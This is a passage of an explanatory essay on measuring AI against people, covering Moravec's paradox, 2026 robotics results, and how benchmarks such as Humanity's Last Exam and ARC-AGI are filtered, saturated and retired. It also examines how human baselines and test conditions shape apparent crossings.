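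Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* develops this into a more detailed argument, which the research group calls speculative. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs and the brain about 100 trillion connections, so genes cannot specify the strength of each connection. Evolution can only have shaped the brain's general design and how it learns. Epoch AI estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the first billion seconds (roughly 30 years) of life. Leading AI systems use more computation than that, and far more data. If they also learned as efficiently as the brain, they would already be superhuman, so Epoch AI infers that the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks.

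The tasks at which people outperform machines should be those that have been under strong selection for a long time. Sight and movement, for example, are old and have mattered greatly for survival. Basic communication is also old, but an animal gains little from communicating well when others of its species do it badly, and computers exchange information much faster than people do.

This version of the paradox predicts how hard a task will be for machines whether or not anybody finds the task interesting, so selective attention cannot account for it. A researcher could test the prediction by drawing tasks at random, ranking them by how long and how strongly evolution had worked on them, and checking whether machines learned the lowest-ranked tasks first, but nobody has done so. Narayanan also doubts the biology. He suggests, acknowledging that this is speculation, that reasoning may depend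 on the older abilities, so a machine might not be able to learn it without them. The early reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules.

Ranking tasks this way is difficult because nobody can observe how strongly evolution worked on a skill. Epoch AI proposes an indirect measure: how far the best people outperform the median person after the same amount of training. A large gap would mean that evolution had done little to improve the skill and machines should take over the task early. For example, some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others for genetic reasons, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies the idea to American jobs. It combines variation among people with the supply of data, the amount of knowledge that is hard to put into words,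 and the brain's efficiency relative to neural networks.

This measure has floor and ceiling effects. Almost any adult can learn never to lose at tic-tac-toe, so the best players are hardly better than the median, and the measure would wrongly predict that machines struggle with the game. People also do not vary in their ability to read an undeciphered script, because nobody can do it. The measure is least informative on tasks that are easy for everyone or hard for everyone. Researchers tend to ignore many of these tasks, so checking the measure only against well-known examples would probably make it look more accurate than it is. Epoch AI does treat it as one signal among many, and tic-tac-toe does not count against the evolutionary account itself, because the game is far too recent for evolution to have affected how well people play it.

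### Mathematics and robots in 2026

Epoch AI expects machines to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research early, along with software engineering, writing novels, composing music and parts of senior management. It expects them to take over the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. Narayanan, by contrast, wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning capable of replacing human expertise in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved".

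Epoch AI's prediction has done better for mathematics. By September, Wang and colleagues could cite AI breakthroughs on long-standing open problems as a sign that the latest systems were comparable to highly skilled human researchers. This counts against Narayanan's statement in at least one field of research, but not against his suggestion that AI may be held back wherever it can't get quick and accurate feedback, as in legal argument. Mathematics is new in evolutionary terms, but it is also unusually easy to check, because a computer can check a formal proof, so AI's early success there fits either explanation. Senior management would be a better test. Epoch AI expects machines to take over parts of it fairly early, because people differ so much in how well they do it, although it also warns that training data is scarce. But it can take years to find out whether a chief executive's decision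 was a good one, so if feedback matters most, machines should take over management late.

Narayanan was more open to surprises in robotics. He called it "false comfort" to assume that robots will improve slowly, since a breakthrough like the one in vision could come at any time. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that takes in images and instructions and controls a robot's movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), compares its success rates on seven household and workshop tasks with those of an earlier model. The rate for picking up pastries with tongs rose from 5% to 100%, for closing a toolbox lid from 0% to 93%, and for folding trousers from 0% to 40%.

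These seven tasks are not typical. Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks and reported that success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to the earlier model, depending on the type of task, so they at most doubled. The rate more than doubled on all seven listed tasks, and on five it rose from zero. The progress is real, but anyone who judges it by the published examples will overestimate it.

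The same model helped to control a humanoid robot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of a bin and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, with a success rate of 96%. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the pace of the line. The number of attempts matters because with 24 successes in 25 the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, while with 960 in 1,000 it would be within about a percentage point of 96%. Neither of the two Chinese reports gives a score for human workers, who presumably misplace far fewer than one bracket in 25. The trial is good evidence that a robot can now do this job most of the time, but not that it does the job as well as people do.

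Robots have also surprised people who set out to find their limits. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* is an interview with a man who designed tasks he thought would need new methods. He expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. They had learned from demonstrations in which a person operated the robot by remote control, often hundreds of times for one task. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible.

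Such results suggest that robots lagged partly because they had little to learn from. Language models could learn from a vast stock of writing, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how hands move. This is consistent with Epoch AI's view that machines will learn a task earlier when they can train on much more data than a person meets in a lifetime. The order of automation could therefore change quickly if companies pay for enough demonstrations.

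So far the order has held. Machines have solved open problems in mathematics, while a leading robot model succeeds at folding trousers in two out of five attempts. Physical skills have taken longer than even Moravec expected. In 1991 he predicted that general-purpose robots that could find and handle most nearby objects would start work in factories between about 2000 and 2010, yet the Mercedes-Benz trial was still a proof of concept in 2026. People who predicted slow progress in robotics were right for several decades, but recent gains fit poorly with the idea that progress must stay slow.

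How well a language model can operate a robot also depends on which controls the tester gives it. In tests by the AI company Anthropic, language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned how to move. Google DeepMind divided the work at Mercedes-Benz in a similar way, with one model keeping track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. A tester who counts "operating a robot" as a single task could therefore record it as either hard or easy for language models.

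## How does the way tests are built and retired produce gaps and crossing points?

Benchmarks tend to follow a similar course. Designers pick items that current machines fail, so the first scores are low. Developers raise the scores over months or years, and at some point a machine passes the human baseline. The benchmark soon reaches saturation, with the best systems bunched near the top, and someone releases a harder test. The designers' rules guarantee some parts of this course, such as the low start, whatever machines can do in general, but nobody knows other parts, such as how long the climb will take, until developers try.

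### Questions that machines fail

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions from more than a hundred academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organized it after leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. Nearly 1,000 specialists competed for $500,000 in prizes to write questions, and a program tried each draft on several leading models. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. The specialists made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening. Human reviewers then picked the final set.

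The first published scores ran from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which answered only the questions without pictures. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design". In an invented example of such a design, a model answers 600 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and the designers keep only the 400 it got wrong. Its score on the finished test, based on that run, is 0%. A model that had answered 950 correctly would also score 0% on its own 50 failures, so the score doesn't measure how many candidates either model could answer. In the real case, more than four in five attempts failed to produce a question that passed the filter. Together, the models could evidently answer many of the questions specialists wrote to defeat them, although some attempts were presumably revisions of the same question.

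The same model may score above zero when it takes the finished test again. Suppose it always answers 500 of the candidate questions correctly, never answers 300, and gets the other 200 right half the time. On the first run it fails 400 questions, the 300 it never answers and 100 of the 200 it sometimes does, and the finished test keeps those 400. On a second run it gets about 50 of those 100 right and scores about 12.5%, without having improved. Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores to this kind of noise and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

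The filter consisted of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three models from OpenAI's o1 family. Grok 2, from xAI, was not part of the filter and still scored only 3.0%, so the filter did not cause all of the gap. The questions were hard for models of that generation more widely, which the filtering rule did not guarantee.

Keeping only the questions that models fail also collects questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong. If a model can answer 60% of the 970 sound questions, the designers keep 388 sound questions and 30 faulty ones, so 7% of the test is faulty. If the model can answer 97% of the sound questions, they keep 29 sound questions and 30 faulty ones, so just over half the test is faulty. Designers who filter with better models therefore depend more on people to check the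 remaining questions. Phan and colleagues audited samples of their questions and estimated that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of them. Not every disagreement is an error, but the highest attainable score, as on MMLU, may be well below 100%.

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but progress was slower. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) gives about 38% as the top score on the public leaderboard early in 2026. In November, Voss's *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (2026) gave the best score without tools as 46.9%, by Claude Opus 4.7. The true best is probably higher, because Anthropic has released newer models. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, ranks first on the HLE-Diamond test, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

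Voss also writes that human experts still lead the best AI by more than 40 points, but the results that Phan and colleagues published include scores only for models. No one person is an expert in a hundred subjects, so a human score would depend on how a tester chose a panel and which members answered which questions. Without an agreed human baseline, the exam can show that models are improving, but there is no definite point at which they overtake human experts.

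### Puzzles that people can solve

The AI researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The designers aim for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, but their formal criteria for admitting a puzzle mostly concern people.

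For the first version of ARC-AGI, two people tried the hidden tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, concede that this was not a reliable human baseline. For the second version, they paid 407 people to attempt the candidate tasks and kept a task only if at least two people each solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. The third version consists of small games without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. To limit wins by luck, the developers also required that a player making random moves win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

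| Test | Condition for keeping an item | Early machine scores | Recent machine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | All models fail it (one may pass if it is multiple choice) | 2.7–13.4% | At least 46.9% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | No fixed rule; two people checked the hidden tasks | 20% (winner of the first contest, 2020) | Above 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solve one or more test grids | 3.0% or less | 91.25% |
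| ARC-AGI-3 | At least two of ten people complete every level | 0.1–0.5% | 62.7% to 100%, depending on the set-up |

The recent figure for ARC-AGI-1 comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and the one for ARC-AGI-2 from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games follows directly from its rule and does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. If only one person in five can complete a game, the chance that at least two people in a group of ten complete it is about 62%. A game that most people fail could therefore easily enter the test and count towards the 100%. Many of the real games were easier, and six or more people solved them. For ARC-AGI-2, where the foundation also describes every task as solvable by people, the average success rate per task was 75%. A machine that solves 80% of the tasks would score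 below the 100% that people reach as a group but above what one person usually achieves.

None of these rules requires a machine to fail a particular puzzle, so the low early scores are more of a discovery than those on Humanity's Last Exam. But the designers still tried to make scores low. Programs had solved about half of the first version's hidden tasks by trying huge numbers of possible rules, so Chollet and colleagues designed the second version to resist that method.

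The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 widens the gap further. The score for each level is the human baseline's number of actions divided by the machine's, with the ratio squared, up to a cap. A machine that finishes every game but needs twice as many actions as the baseline on each level therefore scores 25%, rather than the 50% it would score without squaring. The foundation says it squares the ratio to separate near-human play from clumsy play.

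Part of the early gap came from how the testers connected the models to the games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with a plain prompt and 97.1% with a harness, software that manages things like a model's memory and tools. Researchers had built this harness with some of the public games in mind, and in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a more general change, using settings that let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense long sessions, neither of which depends on knowing the games.

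### The climb on a common scale

*Plotting Progress in AI* (Kiela, Thrush and colleagues, 2023) is the source of a widely reproduced chart of rising AI test scores. Our World in Data republishes it as *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, with data from 1998 to 2023. The chart covers twelve benchmarks, from recognizing handwritten digits to solving school mathematics problems. All the benchmarks' lines start the same distance below a horizontal line representing human performance and rise towards it, and many cross it.

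To put different benchmarks on one scale, Kiela and colleagues convert every machine score X to

(X − Human) / |Start − Human|

where Start is the best machine result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The first result then always becomes −1 and the human score always becomes 0. (Our World in Data multiplies by 100, so its lines start at −100.) The common starting depth is a product of this formula and says nothing about how far behind machines were.

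Consider two invented benchmarks on which people score 90. Machines start at 40 on one and at 80 on the other.

| Invented benchmarks | Machines start at 40 | Machines start at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| First point on the chart | (40 − 90)/50 = −1 | (80 − 90)/10 = −1 |
| After a gain of five points | (45 − 90)/50 = −0.9 | (85 − 90)/10 = −0.5 |
| Time to reach people at five points a year | 10 years | 2 years |
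| Position of a perfect score | +0.2 | +1 |

The same gain looks five times as large on the second benchmark, and a perfect score there seems to put machines much further ahead of people. The starting score also depends on which systems the benchmark's creators happened to test. If they had tested only weak systems on the second benchmark and reported 40, its line would have jumped from −1 to −0.2 as soon as somebody tried an existing system that scores 80, although machines had not improved. The steepness of these lines is therefore poor evidence that machines are passing people faster than they used to.

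The chart cannot show several kinds of case:

- Tests without a human score are missing, because the formula needs one.
- A test on which machines led from the start would begin at +1, not −1, and one on which they started level with people would require division by zero.
- Tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark are missing.
- A benchmark that developers ignored has only its first result and so no line. Kiela and colleagues chose well-known language benchmarks for their update, and a benchmark usually becomes well known because many teams compete on it.
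- Differences among people disappear, since the human line is flat whether the baseline came from students or specialists.

Even the exceptions on the chart partly reflect selection. Kiela and colleagues note that BIG-Bench Hard still had a relatively large gap in 2023. Our World in Data describes that benchmark as a set of tasks on which models did worse than people, so its makers had chosen the tasks because of the gap. Developers' later gains on it were real, as were the gains on the other eleven benchmarks.

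### Crossings that come from taking the best result

Reports usually compare the human baseline with the best machine score to date. When many teams submit models, the best score is partly due to luck, which can put it above the human baseline even if no model is as good as people.

If ten models would each answer 88% of an endless supply of similar questions correctly, their scores on a 400-question test would still vary by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is √(0.88 × 0.12/400), or 1.6 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best model should score about 90.5%. If people score 90%, AI will appear to have passed them. Each model has only about a 12% chance of reaching 90%, but there is about a 73% chance that at least one of the ten will. With a hundred such models,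 the expected best score would be about 92%.

This calculation assumes that the models make independent errors. In practice they all answer the same 400 questions, and many were trained on similar text, so their scores rise or fall together when the set of questions is unusually easy or hard. This reduces the best model's expected lead over the average. If the correlation between the models' scores over many such tests were 0.75, the lead would be half as large, and the best model would be expected to score about 89.3%, just short of people. A longer test also reduces the lead. With 4,000 questions and independent errors, the expected best score is 88.8%.

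A tester can check whether the winner was lucky by giving it new questions, on which a model of this kind should fall back to about 88%. It would also be fair to compare the best of ten machines with the best of ten people, or the machines' average with the people's average.

Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry in the 2020 ARC-AGI-1 contest solved 20% of the hidden tasks, while all the entries together solved 49%. Crediting "AI" with every task that at least one program solved would more than double the best score, although no single entry scored that high. The organizers also used the same 100 hidden tasks in four contests and gave entrants about 10,000 scores on them, so entrants could keep changes that raised their scores only because they suited those 100 tasks.

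The date of the crossing on ARC-AGI-1 also depends on which machine and which people are compared. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% using a very large amount of computing power, and Chollet and colleagues say it passed the nominal human baseline. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting. Average online workers solve 77% of the public tasks, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, and the two original testers scored 97% and 98% on the hidden tasks. The preview therefore scored higher than the workers but lower than the testers, and the released version scored lower than both groups. These comparisons are rough because the groups did not all attempt the same tasks.

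ARC-AGI-3 is a clearer case because the organizers published a full table of results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports twelve scores for one model from September 2026, at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two harnesses. In the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it writes, the scores ran from 17.5% to 62.7%. In OpenAI's own harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, they ran from 96.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score.

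Taking the best of the six scores in OpenAI's harness adds at most about three points, so luck does not explain the crossing. Most of the gain comes from the harness itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model did better in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none" than in the standard one at maximum effort. The article also objects to a popular comparison of the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two scores come from different set-ups.

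ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because the standard one compares models on equal terms, while the other measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The second is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago.

### Saturation in sixty benchmarks

Once several systems score as high as a test allows, their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this in 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the differences between its top models' scores are too small to distinguish from chance and those scores are close to the highest anyone has observed.

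This definition of saturation leaves out human baselines. Comprehensive human scores are often impossible to obtain, and existing ones are measured inconsistently. A benchmark can also remain useful for comparing models after they reach the human baseline. If people score 70% and five models score between 75% and 95%, all five have crossed the baseline, but the test still ranks them. Crossing and saturation are therefore separate events, although news reports often treat them as the same.

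To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's standard error. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the two models tie and approaches 0 as R grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

Akhtar and colleagues' ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more reliable than their figure of 29, which depends on how they calculate the standard error. They treat each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. In an invented case with 400 questions and top scores of 92% and 90%, this gives an index of 0.95 (very high saturation), while counting all 400 questions gives 0.38 (moderate). When they counted every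 question in their own data, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same one of the five categories.

Of the properties studied, a benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Among benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index is calculated using the standard error, which depends on the number of questions. Lengthening a test is still useful, because longer tests can detect smaller differences. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, so the study could easily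 have missed a benefit.

The index alone does not distinguish a finished test from an impossible one. When ARC-AGI-2 was new, the best listed system scored 3.0% and the fifth-best 1.6%. If the test set had 100 tasks, those scores would give an index of about 0.96. Akhtar and colleagues call a high index stagnation when the scores are far from the ceiling, and admit that stagnation is often hard to distinguish from saturation. Later scores showed that ARC-AGI-2 had been neither finished nor impossible. The winner of the 2025 contest reached 24% and the best commercial model 37.6% by that December, as ARC Prize reported, and the winner of the 2026 contest reached 91.25%.

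### Replacement

Evaluators retire saturated tests, which changes how machines appear to compare with people. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) describes how the team behind the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, examined about 50 benchmarks. The best score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, had risen by only 0.1 points in a year. The team left some benchmarks out of its report because they showed so little progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index in September, calling it an exceptional test that models had saturated, and added harder tests of office work and long documents.

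Models score low again on the tests that replace retired ones. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present a set of professional tasks as "a true frontier-level benchmark: even the best model scores just 12%." They offer the low score as a sign of quality. It may be one, but a designer can also get a low score by looking for tasks that models fail. The ARC Prize Foundation wants its series of tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and says explicitly that this gap is by definition a moving target that requires new versions.

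Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody launches one benchmark every year. Machines score 10% on each new one and gain 20 points a year on it, people score 80% on all of them, and evaluators drop a benchmark when machines reach 90%. After the first few years, machines always score 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% on the four benchmarks in use. People lead on all four, by an average of 40 points. Twenty years after the first launch, those scores are still the same, but machines have passed people on the 17 benchmarks that evaluators dropped. Neither the current tests nor the full set of tests is a fair sample of all tasks. Someone who studies only the current tests will think that machines are as far behind as ever, while someone who counts every test ever launched will find machines ahead on 17 out of 21.

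Designers do not always find the gap they are looking for. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that are simple for people and on which a leading model's failure would be surprising. The five best models got 96% to 98% right. A larger gap appeared only when Kelly and colleagues required a model to succeed consistently across four related prompts, which lowered the five models' average to 85.8%. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent attempts would succeed on all four 89% of the time, so much of that drop comes from the stricter rule. The rule is reasonable for anyone who needs a reliable system, but people would lose some marks under it too.

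### Selection against machines

Removing tasks that machines can already do from a test makes machines look worse when the test is released. If they later outscore people on the remaining tasks, the filter cannot be the reason, because it lowered the machines' scores. A crossing on a filtered test is therefore stronger evidence of progress than a crossing on an unfiltered one.

In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate questions, a later model that scores 90% on the 400 kept questions answers 360 that its predecessor got wrong. If it can still answer the other 600, it now answers 96% of all the candidates, up from 60%. By contrast, on an unfiltered test where people score 90% and the predecessor 88%, a gain of two points would be enough for a crossing, and the best of ten models could gain that much by luck. But the filter exaggerates early progress. A model that improves from 60% to 70%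 on all the candidates, while still answering every question it could before, goes from 0% to 25% on the filtered test.

The argument is weaker if developers train for the test after it appears. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its first two versions. While solving ARC puzzles, a Gemini 3 model used the benchmark's matching of numbers to colours in its written reasoning, although the testers' prompt had not mentioned it. Developers can also generate and train on millions of similar puzzles. A model trained this way gets better at that kind of puzzle, but its score is weaker evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar problems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an openly specialized system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, and attributes the result to many separate design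 and training choices.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the hidden games unlike the public ones, which makes them harder to prepare for. It also counted actions because it expected that people would still need fewer of them even after machines learned to finish the games. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline was the median among people who completed the level, a stricter standard than the median among everyone who tried. Less than six months earlier, the best score on the test had been 0.5%.

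## When scores are equal, are abilities equal?

A machine that equals a human baseline has matched the scores of particular people on particular questions under particular conditions. Even if the people, questions and conditions were well chosen, the questions may measure different things in a machine and in a person.

### Who sets the baseline

In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluation and called for more rigour and transparency. According to Romero and colleagues, the review found that researchers often tested few people or whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different sets of questions, and did not report how uncertain the human scores were.

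*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. These disclosures let a reader judge which people the machine has matched, though they don't make the baseline representative.

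The best-known human baseline in image recognition came from one person. In the ImageNet challenge, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the right category was not among five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) puts human error at 5.1%, based on a trained annotator who labelled 1,500 images. A second annotator, on a different sample, had an error rate of about 12.0%. GoogLeNet, a leading program at the time, did worse than the first annotator on the same images, with 6.8% error, but much better than the second, with 5.8%.

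A few months later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%, 0.16 percentage points below the 5.1% human baseline. The baseline came from 1,500 images, so its standard error alone is about 0.57 points, and a lead this small could easily be due to which images the annotator happened to see. If the second annotator had set the baseline, GoogLeNet would already have beaten it by a wide margin. If the baseline had instead counted only the images that both annotators got wrong, which were 2.4% of the 204 they both labelled, the 2015 network would still have been behind.

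The 5.1% human error rate does not describe casual human vision either. The first annotator had practised on images from the challenge and used an interface that showed 13 example photographs beside each category name. Even so, one of the two main kinds of human error was not knowing that the right category existed, which depends more on learning the list of categories than on vision. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* itself says that its result does not show that machines are generally better than people at recognizing objects.

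The mix of categories mattered as well. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) compared newer models with the best human labeller from an earlier study, on the same 1,000 images. The models did better overall, but the person did slightly better on objects. The person scored 99.0% on objects, 95.4% on organisms and 97.4% overall, which implies that a little under half of the images showed organisms. A test with more tools and furniture and fewer animals could have given the person the higher overall score.

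### A scale for the whole world's population

Romero and colleagues build their alternative to such local baselines, a scale tied to all of humanity, in four steps:

1. They collect questions for which human success rates exist. These come from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the reasoning tests ICAR and UK Biobank, and ReliabilityBench, a set of questions for testing language models. They leave out questions that need a picture.
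2. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, attention and natural science. The ratings run from 0 to 5 or more and follow written rubrics. (Researchers also use such ratings to predict which questions a model will pass.)
3. A language model estimates the share p of the world's people who would answer correctly. The prompt contains the question, its answer, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate. On one PISA question about walking speed, for example, 19% of the 15-year-olds succeeded. The model has to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, illness and other differences between those pupils and everyone else.
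4. They convert the share into a level of difficulty, L = −log_B(p), where the base B sets the size of a step.

If 1% of people would succeed and B = 10, then L = −log₁₀(0.01) = 2. For the same 1%, the level would be 2.9 with a base of 5 and 1.3 with a base of 32.

The base matters because a one-level step can mean different things on different scales among the 18. To find the base for an ability, Romero and colleagues take the questions that demand at least as much of that ability as of any other and measure how quickly the estimated human success rate falls as the rating rises. On the scale for volume, which reflects how long a competent person needs for the task, the share of people who succeed falls by a factor of about 32 with each extra level. The factor is about 5 for knowledge and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. A machine that can handle level 3 on all of these scales is therefore more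 exceptional, by human standards, on some than on others.

Some of these estimates are unreliable. The line for understanding other minds slopes the wrong way, as if more demanding questions were easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having too few hard examples.

They also report that, once the scales are comparable, current AI compares better with people in knowledge than in other abilities. This is plausible, since a language model is trained on far more text than any person could read, but they publish no AI scores to show how large the difference is. If they are right, a machine can match people's overall score on a test of both knowledge and reasoning while knowing more and reasoning worse.

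Nobody can check the worldwide estimates directly, so Romero and colleagues checked whether language models could use one group's test results, such as those of the women or the pupils of one country, to predict the results of everyone who took the test. The table compares the models' average errors with the error from assuming that everyone did as well as that group.

| Test | Average error of five language models | Average error with no adjustment |
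|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 points | – |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points |

On ICAR, the models removed between a third and a little over half of the error. On TIMSS, which covers pupils from dozens of countries, three of the five models did worse than no adjustment. They were also worse at ranking the questions by difficulty, with estimates that correlated at 0.53 to 0.71 with the true success rates, compared with an average of 0.83 for the unadjusted figures.

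The errors also grow with cultural distance. In a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, the correlation between estimates and results was about 0.59. In another group, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was 0.02, so the estimates were almost useless for predicting which questions pupils there found hard. Romero and colleagues find it reassuring that the method fails predictably. But most of the world's people live outside the countries where it works, and the scale needs their results most.

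The logarithm magnifies such errors for hard questions. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of the world's people can answer a question and a language model estimates 4%. The error is three points, about as small as in the best estimates on ICAR, but it lowers the level from 2 to 1.4. If half of humanity could answer the question, the same error would change the level by less than 0.03. The scale is therefore least reliable at the top, where people most want to place the strongest machines.

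Even with a perfect estimate, it would be unclear whether all of humanity is the right comparison group. Humanity includes babies and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this may make "human level" easier for AI to reach than a baseline of healthy, educated adults. They reply that any reference works for a unit of measurement, as with the metre, provided everyone uses the same one. That is true of the scale, but readers who hear that a machine has reached "human level" will probably not think of babies. A narrower group has the problem of being very specific, which Romero and colleagues also see in the human sample used for the evaluation group METR's measure of task length.

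### Conditions that hide or create a difference

Even with the right people, a score reflects whatever helped or hindered them during the test. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) addresses this problem with a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested.

When babies watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface, so they seem to know that things fall. They may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands, not because they lack this knowledge. Separating ability from performance can also give evidence that abilities do differ. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach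 a chimpanzee called Nim sign language. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for the limits of both sides. A researcher can give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or set each side a task that suits it. For example, some image-recognition networks label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" with great confidence, while people see bars and swirls. But the networks have to pick from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "bars and swirls". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from a few of the same labels, they picked the networks' labels more often than chance would predict.

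In another case, a change of conditions reversed the result. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until more than half of their participants could no longer name the object. They then measured the "recognition gap", the drop in recognition at the last step. If 90% of people recognize one piece of a photograph and 20% recognize the next smaller piece, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machine-vision programs shown the same pieces. The team concluded that people rely on features that the programs lack.

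Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, pointed out that Ullman's team had used people to choose the pieces. They repeated the search with a neural network, reducing each photograph until the network failed, and found an average gap of 0.99 on the resulting pieces. In an earlier study that also used a machine to select the pieces, it was people who had a small gap.

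The original difference was thus largely a selection effect. A search that stops where people fail will find places where human success drops sharply, and there is no reason for a machine's success to drop at the same places. The figure of 0.99 is the confidence of one network, while 0.71 is an average over many people, each of whom may fail at a slightly different point, so the difference between the figures does not show that the network is more sensitive than people.

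Firestone also gave an example of a difference that seemed to remain in a fair test. Several networks could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Funke and colleagues later used a larger standard network, already trained on ordinary photographs, which reached high accuracy on all the problems of this kind with 28,000 training images. This result does not contradict Firestone, who had limited the conclusion to the networks tested, but it shows how easily a limit of one design can be mistaken for a limit of machines in general. People still need far fewer examples, an advantage that Funke and colleagues attribute at least partly to their lifetime of seeing.

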